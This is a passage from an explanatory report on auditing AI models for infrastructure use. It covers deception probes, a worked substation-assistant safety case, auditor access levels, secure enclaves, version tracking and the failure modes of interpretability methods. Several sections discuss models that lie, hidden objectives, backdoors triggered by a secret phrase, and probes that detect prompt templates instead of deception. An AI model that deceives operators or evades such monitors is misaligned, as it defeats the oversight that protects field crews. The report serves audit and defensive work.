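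The protocol also sets a computing limit in advance, such as one day on a single Nvidia H100 chip. This keeps the developer from presenting evidence that takes too much computation to check, and it keeps the verifier from searching until it finds something. Finally, the verifier publishes a report whatever the result, with a verdict of reproduced, partially reproduced or not reproduced. Without this rule, a developer could presumably keep hiring verifiers until one succeeded.

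### What passing would show

The 0.95 minimum comes from an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which probes separated honest answers from deceptive ones with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. It reflects what researchers achieved in one setting, not how many failures an operator could tolerate. If the probe's scores for honest and deceptive answers form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means the probe catches only about half of the deceptive answers when it wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. A utility would do better to demand a minimum catch rate at a stated rate of false alarms.

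Whether a probe reaches 0.95 also depends on the test cases. When Cooney and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on their own models, its median AUROC was 0.91 on lies they had instructed the models to tell and 0.75 on models trained to lie, so it would have failed both times. The pilot sensibly has the verifier pick the test cases, since that choice influences the result at least as much as the choice of threshold.

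When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the original method, the share of deceptive answers caught at 1% false alarms fell from the reported 96% or more to 73.2%. The released code set the alarm threshold using scores for individual tokens (words or parts of words) pooled across all the calibration answers, but the method as described first averaged the scores within each answer. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so this error doesn't affect the 0.96–0.999 range. A verifier following the pilot's requirements would have missed the error, because rerunning the released code would have given the published figure. Cooney and colleagues found it by rebuilding the method from its description, and an infrastructure audit should have the verifier do the same for at least the main measurement.

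The other two minimums are looser. Seth and Sankarapu give no source for 1.5 standard deviations, and they don't specify what the refusal rate is supposed to vary across. Suppose a model refuses 99% of weapons requests and the verifier measures this in batches of 1,000 prompts. The rate will vary between batches by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a component would meet the minimum if removing it cut refusals from 99% to 98.5%. With batches of 100, the rate would have to fall to 97.5%. The developer must also show that refusals drop below a threshold, but that only helps if somebody sets the threshold well. The comparison before and after training requires only a positive change, which measurement noise alone would produce about half the time.

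All three lines of evidence can agree and still be wrong. For example, safety training might create a direction in the activations that switches on for weapons requests and triggers a refusal. The probe reads that direction, removing it stops the refusals, and it wasn't there before training. Yet the model might still give the same help when the request arrives as a half-filled spreadsheet, because the direction never switches on. The three lines agree because they describe one mechanism on one kind of prompt, and the third may reuse the first one's probe direction. None of them tests for a second route to the forbidden answer. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as when the same flood disables two pressure sensors meant to back each other up.

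Seth and Sankarapu want pilots to include adversarial tests. The most informative test would probably be running the whole protocol on a model with a known fault, such as one that normally refuses but complies after a secret phrase. If that model passes, a certificate for any other model isn't worth much. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if the three lines turned out to be no better than good behavioural tests at separating well-behaved models from sophisticated misbehaving ones.

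The fixed claim form also doesn't fit the claims that motivated the proposal. A verifier can tell from an output whether the model refused, but not whether it has a hidden objective. The nearest substitute claim, that the model "reliably answers honestly about its objectives", can only be checked by a verifier who already knows those objectives. So the pilot as written could strengthen claims about performance and reliance, but it can't certify that a model has no hidden objective.

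### From a mechanism to something an engineer can use

A certificate about a "refusal direction" wouldn't mean much to a switching engineer. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that audits must satisfy eight requirements, covering the whole path from a safety concern to a repaired model, before governance can use them. Under these requirements, domain experts define the safety properties, and technical auditors locate and validate the relevant circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a computation. The explanations must be in terms the experts can use and include an estimate of how much they cover. If somebody corrects the model, auditors must verify that the correction lasts and check it for side effects.

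According to the paper, current methods fail on two of the eight. They can't automatically locate circuits at scale, and they can't faithfully translate what they find into domain concepts with measured coverage.

Barez's research agenda sets out a similar process and proposes measurements for each step, which helps to show why these two steps are hard. One measurement for locating circuits is recall, the share of the components involved that the auditor found. Calculating it requires a complete list of those components, which nobody has for a commercial language model, so Barez would measure it on artificial cases with a known mechanism. For translation, Barez suggests planting errors in a model's predictions and counting how many the experts catch with and without the explanation, and how often the explanation leads them to reject a correct prediction. A utility could run that test with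 its own operators before relying on any explanation.

The two failures limit what an auditor can certify. A well-designed intervention is enough to show that an answer depends on switch positions. Showing that it depends *only* on switch positions requires complete coverage, so nobody can currently certify that for a large language model.

### A substation assistant

Suppose a utility wants a language model to advise operators at a substation. The model reads the recorded positions of the switches, the alarm log and the work orders. It answers questions such as whether a line is isolated, meaning disconnected from every source of supply, but it can't operate switches. An operator who trusts a wrong answer could send a crew to work on a live line, although the crew should still test and earth the line before touching it.

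The utility would set out its reasoning in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of an object, evidence establishes facts, and an argument explains why the facts support the claim. The paper lists seven families of evidence, including mechanistic evidence, test results, expert judgement and field data.

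The main claim here might be that the assistant doesn't put crews at more risk than the present procedure does. One argument for it is that a crew touches a live line only if the assistant is wrong, the operator misses the mistake and the crew's own test fails. These failures aren't independent, since operators who trust the assistant will check less. To show that the assistant is rarely wrong, the utility could cite a test score and add patching evidence that the answers depend on the switch positions. The patching result gives some reason to expect the score to hold for untested combinations of switches. If that result later turns out to be mistaken, the safety case is weaker but still has the test score, the operator's check and the crew's own test.

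Barez and colleagues recommend a similar role for interpretability, as one layer of defence and not a guarantee by itself. A safety case that rested mainly on understanding the model would need much more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, states that an alignment evaluation would have to provide high confidence before it could be a significant part of such a case.

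The utility might draft one claim of each type.

| Draft claim | Type | Could an assessor certify it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers no more than 1 in 1,000 isolation questions at this substation wrongly. | Performance | Yes, from outputs. About 3,000 randomly chosen questions without an error would give 95% confidence. |
| Its answers to those questions depend on the recorded switch positions. | Reliance | Yes, for listed conditions, if the auditor has white-box access and the model is of moderate size. |
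| The model can write valid commands for the substation's control system. | Capability | Yes. One working command proves it. |
| The model has no objective that would lead it to mislead operators. | Absence | No. An assessor could certify only what a stated search found. |
| A probe flags at least 80% of answers that misstate a switch position the model has read correctly, and no more than 1% of other answers. | Alarm | Only for kinds of misstatement that auditors can produce on purpose. |

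The third claim is worth certifying because, if it is true, the utility knows that the lack of a connection to the switches is an important safeguard and that nobody should add one casually.

A certificate for the second claim could read:

> When an operator asks whether a line is isolated, the assistant's answer depends on the switch positions in its input. To test this, the auditor wrote 1,000 pairs of cases that differ in the position of one switch, so that the correct answer changes. Copying the activations that carry this position from one case to the other changed the assistant's answer in at least 95% of pairs. In a second set of pairs that differ only in the wording of the work order, copying the activations that carry the wording changed the answer in no more than 1%. The auditor fixed both limits before running the experiment. This certificate covers only the model whose weights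 the annex identifies, with version 14 of its instructions, at the named substation, for questions in English, with switch positions supplied as a table. The auditor does not certify that the answers are correct, that the recorded positions match the real switches, or that nothing else influences the answers. The certificate does not cover advice on earthing or on the order of switching, and it is not evidence about hidden objectives. It expires twelve months after signature, or immediately if anyone changes the weights, the instructions or the format of the table. If more than 1 in 1,000 answers in any quarter contradict the table, the certificate lapses until the auditor has explained why.

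The claim excludes real switches because a stuck sensor would give the assistant a wrong position, and no audit of the model could detect that. The claim is also a simplification, because "the activations that carry this position" implies that the model keeps the information in one place. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) recommends listing such simplifications and asking whether each is true enough for the decision. This one is probably true enough if the copying experiment succeeds in 95% of pairs. The auditor should still examine the other 5%, where the model may be using a second copy of the information.

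The expiry terms are likely to cause the most trouble. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update outside the system owner's control. If the utility uses the assistant through a vendor's online service, an update could cause the certificate to expire without anyone at the substation noticing, so the contract would need to fix the version or require notice of every change.

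The utility would probably also have to commission the evidence itself. Barrett and colleagues considered a hypothetical robot manufacturer that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the underlying model, which they could include in their own safety cases, but that frontier developers don't currently provide these.

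## Getting access and tying the certificate to one model

Auditing the substation assistant requires reading and overwriting the model's activations. Only the model's developer can allow that, and it may have no contract with the utility and little interest in one substation. Even if the developer agrees, the audit is useful only if the control room runs, and continues to run, the same model the auditor examined.

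### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out most of the vocabulary that researchers now use to describe auditors' access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its gradients, which measure how much a small change in one value would change the output. Outside-the-box access covers records such as training data, code and the developer's own test results, which help an auditor decide what to look for. For example, if most of a runway network's training images came from two airports, the auditor should check whether the network relies on something peculiar to those two.

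Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, which lets the auditor run any experiment that full white-box access allows but not copy the weights. An infrastructure auditor should probably ask for this, since the audit requires only the results of experiments and developers usually worry most about someone stealing the weights.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) turned these categories into three levels that also cover records and time.

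| Level | Access to the model | Records | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and written reasoning, including from earlier versions and versions without safety training | System prompt, topics left out of training, brief statements about internal tests | Behavioural tests |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the auditor's data, control over sampling, and output probabilities | Adds tool settings and the methods of internal tests | More precise behavioural tests, and attempts to draw out hidden abilities |
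| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and gradients | Adds details of the training data and full internal test reports | Probes, activation patching and dictionary learning |

An interpretability audit therefore needs AL3. Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could clearly provide AL2 today, but a developer could make that seemingly generous offer and the auditor would still be unable to train a probe. In January 2026 they wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that some evaluators do get weights for this kind of work, though these are mostly people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees.

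Evaluators also have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. A patching study would be hard to finish in a week if the evaluators first had to find the right activations.

These levels are meant for frontier models. The vendor of a small fault detector has less to lose and could hand over the whole network under a confidentiality agreement. In either case, the certificate should state what access the auditor had, because nobody can properly interpret an audit's result without knowing this, as Casper and colleagues argue.

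### Who holds what the auditor needs

Suppose the utility bought its assistant from an integrator, a company that built the product on another company's language model. The utility has the switch records and past questions that would make realistic test cases. The integrator has the assistant's instructions and the code that turns switch positions into a table. The model's developer has the weights and the training records. A patching experiment needs something from all three, because the result means little if the auditor ran the model with the wrong instructions or on cases that never occur.

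The utility, the integrator and the developer also have reasons not to share what they hold. The utility's network data could help an attacker, the integrator's instructions may be much of what it sells, and the developer's weights are worth far more than this contract. The agreement that Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires between integrator and developer is unlikely to help. A utility's best chance is probably to press the integrator, which has more leverage over the developer because it buys for many customers.

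### Routes to the model's internals

The simplest route is to visit the developer and work on its machines. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer this on security grounds but consider it unfeasible for now, because no international body has the authority to inspect and governments may fear espionage. Those objections mostly concern foreign inspections of the most powerful models. A utility buying a fault detector can write a visit into the contract, much as it would when buying a power transformer. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, including escorts, accounts that expire automatically and bans on wireless connections. The main drawback is the staff time a visit takes on both sides.

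A developer could instead run the auditor's experiments on its own servers and return the results. The weights would stay on those servers, though Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who sees enough activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Tlaie and Farrell list threats to remote evaluations that range from an evaluator leaving a password in an unsecured folder to state espionage. The auditor faces a risk too, because the developer could run the experiments on a different model.

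Access is easiest with an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. The auditor needs nobody's permission and can keep a copy for as long as the certificate lasts. Some developers also publish the base model (the version from before instruction training), so the auditor can compare the two. But the training data usually stay private, and attackers can study the same weights. The utility also has to run the model itself or find a host it can check.

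Trask and colleagues explain how a secure enclave, which is meant for parties who don't trust each other, works. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that confirm the key is genuine. When the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next layer before handing over control, and the chip signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation. The auditor checks that the signature is valid, that the attestation is fresh, and that the hashes match those of the software both sides agreed on. The auditor sends in the test cases and the developer sends in the weights only after these checks pass. Neither side's code runs until both have approved it. The chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, so the company that owns the computer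 can't read it.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a pilot in which outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. The evaluators saw only outputs, so this wasn't an interpretability audit. They couldn't fully inspect the proprietary parts of Google's code for running the model, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google also owned the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust it more than the design is meant to require. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes an earlier prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, suggests a partial remedy: if the model's structure is public, only the weights need to stay secret and anyone can inspect the rest.

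Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. An interpretability audit would probably make the code review harder. The developer would have to make sure that the auditor's code exports summaries, such as the share of answers that changed, and not activations that someone could use to reconstruct the model.

Enclaves also have security limits. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one common design, assumes that whoever physically hosts the machine won't attack the hardware, but researchers have demonstrated practical hardware attacks. An auditor guarding against a dishonest developer should therefore avoid using an enclave in the developer's own building. Researchers have also undermined attestation on one older generation of chips with software alone (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026), so the choice of chip matters. *AI Security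 Priorities* (2026) warns that enclaves were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries such as states. A frontier developer could reasonably cite this when refusing to send its weights to someone else's machine.

### Whether enclaves can handle large models

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu wrote that models above 405 billion parameters were out of reach for now because enclaves couldn't host them without "prohibitive overhead". Their lower range of 7 to 70 billion parameters is well supported. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) ran models in that range in enclaves on ordinary processors, and found that enclaves on H100 chips reduced throughput by 4–8%.

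The upper limit no longer holds, at least for running a model. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 397-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight B200 chips, with and without the enclave's protections. The protections reduced throughput by 11% with short inputs and 2% with long ones. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the result, but they ran each comparison on the same machine and describe the setups in which enclaves performed badly. One standard configuration lost 34–39% of its throughput on a single chip until they changed the software.

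The 397-billion-parameter model uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token. A model that used all of them would probably need more traffic between chips, which the encryption slows. But the traffic-heavy setups tested on several chips lost at most about 15% of their speed once properly configured, which an audit can easily tolerate.

Enclaves slow interpretability work more than ordinary use. They add a fixed delay to each instruction sent to the chip, which software normally offsets by bundling hundreds of instructions together. An auditor who stops the model between layers to overwrite activations, known as patching, would probably lose much of that bundling. When instructions were not bundled, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 2.4 times in a synthetic test and 1.9 times on a small real model. A day's patching might therefore take two or three days in an enclave, which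 is inconvenient but not prohibitive.

The limit now seems to be what fits on one machine. The eight chips have about 1,460 GB of usable memory in total, enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each. Larger models need several machines, and the protections block the fastest way of moving data between them. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect, and Trask and colleagues treat clusters of enclaves as future work. Developers also still have competitive reasons not to share a base model, which is the other obstacle Seth and Sankarapu identify. The remaining uncertainty about enclave audits is mostly about permission, security and the lack of a published trial, much less about speed.

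### What to put in the contract

Whichever route the utility takes, it needs a contractual right to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing, with especially strong ones for high-stakes uses. For the substation assistant, the utility could ask for these terms before it signs:

- An auditor of the utility's choice may run agreed experiments on the model's activations, on site or in an enclave, and the integrator will obtain the developer's consent.
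- The developer will keep the audited version available until the certificate expires.
- The integrator will give notice before anyone changes the weights, instructions, input format or tools, with enough time to repeat the tests.
- The integrator will supply evidence of which version is running, and the utility may stop using the product without penalty if that evidence fails.

A large developer may refuse a small customer the first two. The utility then has to choose between using an open-weight model, making a narrower claim that outputs alone can support, and doing without the product. The utility is much better off finding this out before buying.

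### Showing that the audited model is the one running

For a model the utility runs on its own equipment, the standard tool is a cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different string. The auditor records the hash in the certificate, and anyone who has the file can recompute it. Tlaie and Farrell recommend checking a hash or signature before an evaluation begins, so that nobody can substitute a cleaned-up model. They also suggest logging submissions on a blockchain, but a signed annex to the certificate would probably be enough.

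The hash should cover everything that shapes the output, including the instructions and the code that prepares the input. Someone has to explain any mismatch, but it doesn't always mean that the model behaves differently, since saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. The check also has to happen on the device that runs the model, preferably at every start, because the controller in the substation may not be running the same file as the server.

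A certificate is harder to tie to a hosted model because the utility never sees the model file. Hosts commonly offer "pinned" versions, which are supposed to stay the same, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers have no practical way to verify this. It gives the example of Grok on X, where modified instructions reached users three times in 2025. X's sister company xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

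Chauvin and colleagues developed a program to watch for such changes. Every hour, it sends the model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These fluctuate a little from one request to the next, so the program compares averages over several requests and flags a change if they differ by more than chance would explain. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and at GPT-4.1's prices it would cost 14 cents a year. The researchers watched 189 hosted models for over four months. At the six hosts with the most frequent changes, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per model per year. The method can't tell what caused a change, so some of these may have come from new chips or software. At those rates, at least one change would be quite likely during the life of a twelve-month certificate.

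The method can't be used on most hosted models, because only 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, returned the necessary probabilities. Other tests need only the model's text output. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a host's answers with those of a reference copy, and can detect a host that has swapped in a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. The tester needs the copy, so this works only for open-weight models. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model, and cautions that legitimate differences in how a host runs a model can look like substitution. The paper's standard allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10% for an honest host, which is low enough to justify questioning the vendor but too high to justify cancelling a certificate.

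Attestation gives stronger evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its instructions. A utility could check each session against the certificate. Attestation shows only which software the machine loaded; the audit is supposed to determine whether that software is any good. For a hosted model with a safety role, attestation seems worth insisting on. If a host won't provide it, the auditor should state in the certificate that its link to the running model depends on the vendor's unverified claim.

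### Changes that should reopen a certificate

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The draft certificate for the substation assistant already works this way, which is safe but expensive if the vendor updates the model every month. A more practical scheme would repeat only as much of the audit as each update requires.

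| Change | Effect on the certificate | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Void | The whole audit |
| Fine-tuning or compression | Suspended | Patching experiments, probe error rates and the meaning of any dictionary features |
| New instructions or input format | Suspended | Patching and probe tests with the new text |
| New tools | Suspended | The safety case first, then any tests it now needs |
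| New site, language or type of equipment | Doesn't cover the new conditions | Tests on cases from those conditions |
| New chips or serving software, same weights | Continues after a check | A sample of the original cases |

Giving a model new tools can matter more than changing its weights. For example, connecting the assistant to the switches would remove a safeguard that the safety case relies on, even though every result about the model's internals might still be correct.

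Auditors would save a lot of work if they could reuse their instruments after an update, and some evidence suggests that they can reuse probes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on the output of a stronger one. Fine-tuning had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Part of the reason is geometric, since a 35-degree rotation by itself would leave cos 35°, or about 82%, of the separation between the two groups. The probes kept 88–98% of the separation in the reasoning models.

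AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, though, so an auditor would still need to remeasure false alarms. The probes were already prone to them, flagging 29–42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful in a second set of prompts.

Changing a model's prompt may degrade a probe more than changing its weights. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with the original prompt, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After the researchers adapted the prompt to the task, the same probe scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Filler text of the same length had a similar effect, so even a meaningless change to the prompt can degrade a probe. Tsatsos gave every model identical text, which may be why the probes in that study kept working. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks, but it's a good reason not to let a vendor treat a new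 system prompt as a minor edit.

Results for learned dictionaries are mixed. Tsatsos summarises a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, in which a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained for it, but on a small Gemma model the base dictionary fitted the chat version poorly. The effect of compression also varies by model and method. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested existing dictionaries on models after pruning, which removes some of the weights. For Gemma 3 1B, the dictionary left 1.1% of the variation in the activations unexplained before pruning. With half the weights removed, that rose to 2.4% under a method called Wanda and 7.7% under one that removes the smallest weights. For Gemma 2 2B, the simpler method raised the unexplained share from 27% to 53%. The change log should therefore name the compression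 method and the amount.

An auditor can fit a new dictionary after each update, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that the features still mean the same thing. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) examined models retrained on their own output. Old dictionaries fitted these models less and less well, and training the dictionaries further largely restored the fit. In one of the two model families, however, the relevant information had become less concentrated in individual features. An auditor who kept the old labels could therefore explain the model incorrectly despite a good fit score.

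### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical-device regulators already deal with software that changes after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

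Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count. A utility that substantially modifies a high-risk system itself, for instance by fine-tuning it for a new purpose, can take on the provider's legal duties.

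Developers benefit from planning changes under both approaches, but the FDA reviews the plan, whereas most infrastructure providers in the EU assess their own systems. They could list seasonal retraining as a planned change and choose their own tests for it without outside approval. A retrained network could keep its test score while starting to rely on a different cue. This would make a certificate about reliance false, but it wouldn't necessarily count as a substantial modification under the EU definition, because the Act has no requirement about which cues a network uses.

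An infrastructure certificate would do better to follow the FDA's approach, with the auditor approving the plan. For the substation assistant, the plan might allow fine-tuning on new work orders. After each update, the auditor would rerun the patching experiment on fresh pairs of cases, and the certificate would remain valid if copying the switch position still changed at least 95% of answers. The plan should let the auditor search again for the activations that carry the position, because fine-tuning may have moved them. It should also require the auditor to compare each version with the one in the original audit, not just with the previous version, because small, acceptable changes could add up to a model the auditor would not have certified.

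## Choosing the methods and checking that they work

Once an auditor can experiment on the right model, the claim largely determines the method. A claim about an alarm's error rates usually requires testing a linear probe, and a claim about what an answer depends on requires activation patching. Dictionary learning is mostly useful earlier, when nobody yet knows what to look for. Each method has a typical way of producing a convincing but wrong result, and someone reading the finished certificate usually couldn't tell, so the auditor has to test the method as well as the model.

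### Linear probes

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the substation assistant registers that a particular switch is open. The auditor writes a few thousand cases, half of them with the switch open, runs the model on each and records the activations h₁, h₂, …, hₙ at one layer once the model has read the question. (Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model, has 5,376 of them per layer for each token.) A standard fitting procedure then finds weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ and a constant b that make the score

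s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

high when the switch is open and low when it is closed. The probe reports "open" whenever s reaches a threshold T. Finally, the auditor measures how often the probe is right on cases that played no part in the fitting.

A good result shows that a weighted sum of the activations can pick out the switch position, or something correlated with it. The second possibility causes a lot of trouble. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models using questions that a system prompt told the model to answer either honestly or falsely. The AUROC was at least 0.998. But in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction, and the probes separated these from the honest examples just as well as they separated real lies. The probes may be detecting an intention to deceive,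 as Kumar notes, or just the fact that the prompt asked for a lie.

*Rift* (2026) describes a similar problem. A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the probe may have learned to recognise that instead, so the result does not establish that it is a general lie detector.

Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on the same activations with random labels, to check whether the first could have fitted almost anything. If the second probe scores nearly as well, the first probe's success is weak evidence about the model. They also recommend using the simplest probe that works, because a complex probe can itself compute the property from unrelated signals.

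Even if the probe reads the right information, the model may not use it. The auditor can test this by erasing the probe's direction from the activations:

**h**′ = **h** − ((**h** · **w**) / (**w** · **w**)) **w**

The erasure removes whatever the probe was reading and keeps everything at right angles to it. If the assistant's answers get worse, the information probably mattered, assuming the erasure didn't damage anything else. If they don't, the auditor has learned little, because the model may hold another copy of the information.

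A method that detects information in a model's activations may not be able to control the related behaviour. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, but steering the activations failed to correct them in all seven models tested. For every model above 410 million parameters, the confidence shown in the model's outputs detected hallucinations at least as well as the probe did. An auditor should run this comparison early, since a measure that needs only outputs is much cheaper than one that needs white-box access.

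### Activation patching

For patching, the auditor needs two cases that differ only in the thing of interest. In one, switch 7 is open and the line is isolated; in the other, the switch is closed and the line is live. The auditor runs the isolated case and saves its activations. The auditor then runs the live case but overwrites the activations at a chosen layer and position with the saved ones, and lets the model compute the rest normally. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the effect of overwriting component k as a difference, which here is

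Δ(k) = F(live case with k overwritten) − F(live case)

F measures which answer the model assigns a higher probability. A common choice is the logarithm of the probability of "isolated" divided by the probability of "live". If F is +3 in the isolated case, −3 in the live case and +1.5 after the overwriting, then Δ is 4.5. The full gap between the cases is 6, so the copied activations account for 75% of it.

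This is stronger evidence than a probe's score because the auditor made a change and saw it alter the answer. A negative result is much weaker evidence because networks often contain redundant pathways, and some compensate when a researcher disables a component. Lan and colleagues list this compensation, called the "Hydra effect", among the common pitfalls. If the assistant stores the switch position in two places, disabling either one leaves the answer unchanged, and an auditor who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters. Testing components in groups helps, but a model with a thousand components already has 499,500 pairs, so nobody can test every combination. Barez and colleagues add that components outside the main mechanism may handle edge cases, which are often what infrastructure operators worry about.

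Copying activations between cases also gives better evidence of a component's role than removing them. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a component a role because the behaviour breaks without it and recovers when it is restored. A radio's power supply would pass that test, although it doesn't carry the music. A component that carries the switch position differs in that copying its activations into another case changes the answer to match the copied position.

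The choice of F can produce a spurious effect. Suppose overwriting a component raises the probability of "isolated" from 10% to 20%, but the probability of "live" also rises from 10% to 20% because the model is now less likely to begin with some other word. The effect looks large if F is the probability of "isolated", but there is no effect if F is the ratio of the two probabilities. Lan and colleagues work through a hypothetical audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks, in which the auditors reproduce the main results on fresh data but reject the study because of this mistake.

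When researchers avoid these problems, patching and related experiments can give a convincing account of a mechanism. The best example is probably the "induction" mechanism described by Barez and colleagues. A small two-layer model that reads A B C A B predicts C. One component copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also records the B before it. Another component matches the current token, B, to that record and so finds C. Disabling components of this kind damages the model's ability to continue repeated sequences, and they appear in training at the same time as that ability sharply improves. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

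### Dictionary learning

To build a dictionary, the auditor runs a large amount of ordinary text through the model and records the activations **z** at one layer. Training then looks for directions **d**₁, **d**₂, … and, for each input, amounts x₁, x₂, … that make the following as small as possible:

‖**z** − (x₁**d**₁ + x₂**d**₂ + …)‖² + λ(|x₁| + |x₂| + …)

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the λ term penalises using many directions at once. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which each direction is most active and proposes a name for it. Finally, the auditor changes how strongly a direction is active and checks whether the output changes as the name suggests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) took about 12 hours on one A100 chip to train each dictionary of 73,728 directions for a two-billion-parameter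 Gemma model. For models of that size, at least, computing power isn't the main obstacle.

Dictionaries never reconstruct activations exactly. Those trained by Korznikov and colleagues explained about 85% of the variation in real activations. To see what dictionaries tend to miss, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare, and tested four dictionary designs. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them the most common ones. This is a problem for safety audits because a direction that represents an unusual fault is the kind most likely to be missing.

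In an easier test, where all directions were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. Those three still explained about 67% of the variation, so the reconstruction score is a poor way to detect such failures.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained dictionaries with versions in which they fixed the directions or the activity patterns at random values, or kept the directions close to their random starting values. The two kinds scored almost the same.

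| Test on real activations | Partly random dictionary | Fully trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| How well the proposed names fit | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading a concept from a few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact by editing directions | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An auditor who presents a list of well-named directions has therefore shown very little, because a partly random dictionary would have produced one too.

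Dictionaries also do poorly as replacements for simple probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers chose among several kinds of probe for each of 113 classification tasks. When they added probes built on dictionary directions to the options, they chose the new probes for 14 tasks, and overall performance fell slightly. The tasks had plenty of balanced data, and ordinary probes work best under those conditions.

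According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), both kinds of tool can fail on combinations of familiar concepts that were absent from training, when the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Such a combination could easily arise in a control room, such as when a stuck sensor coincides with an unusual maintenance outage. In a toy example, searching for the best few directions separately for each input, instead of relying on the autoencoder's learned shortcut, fixed the problem.

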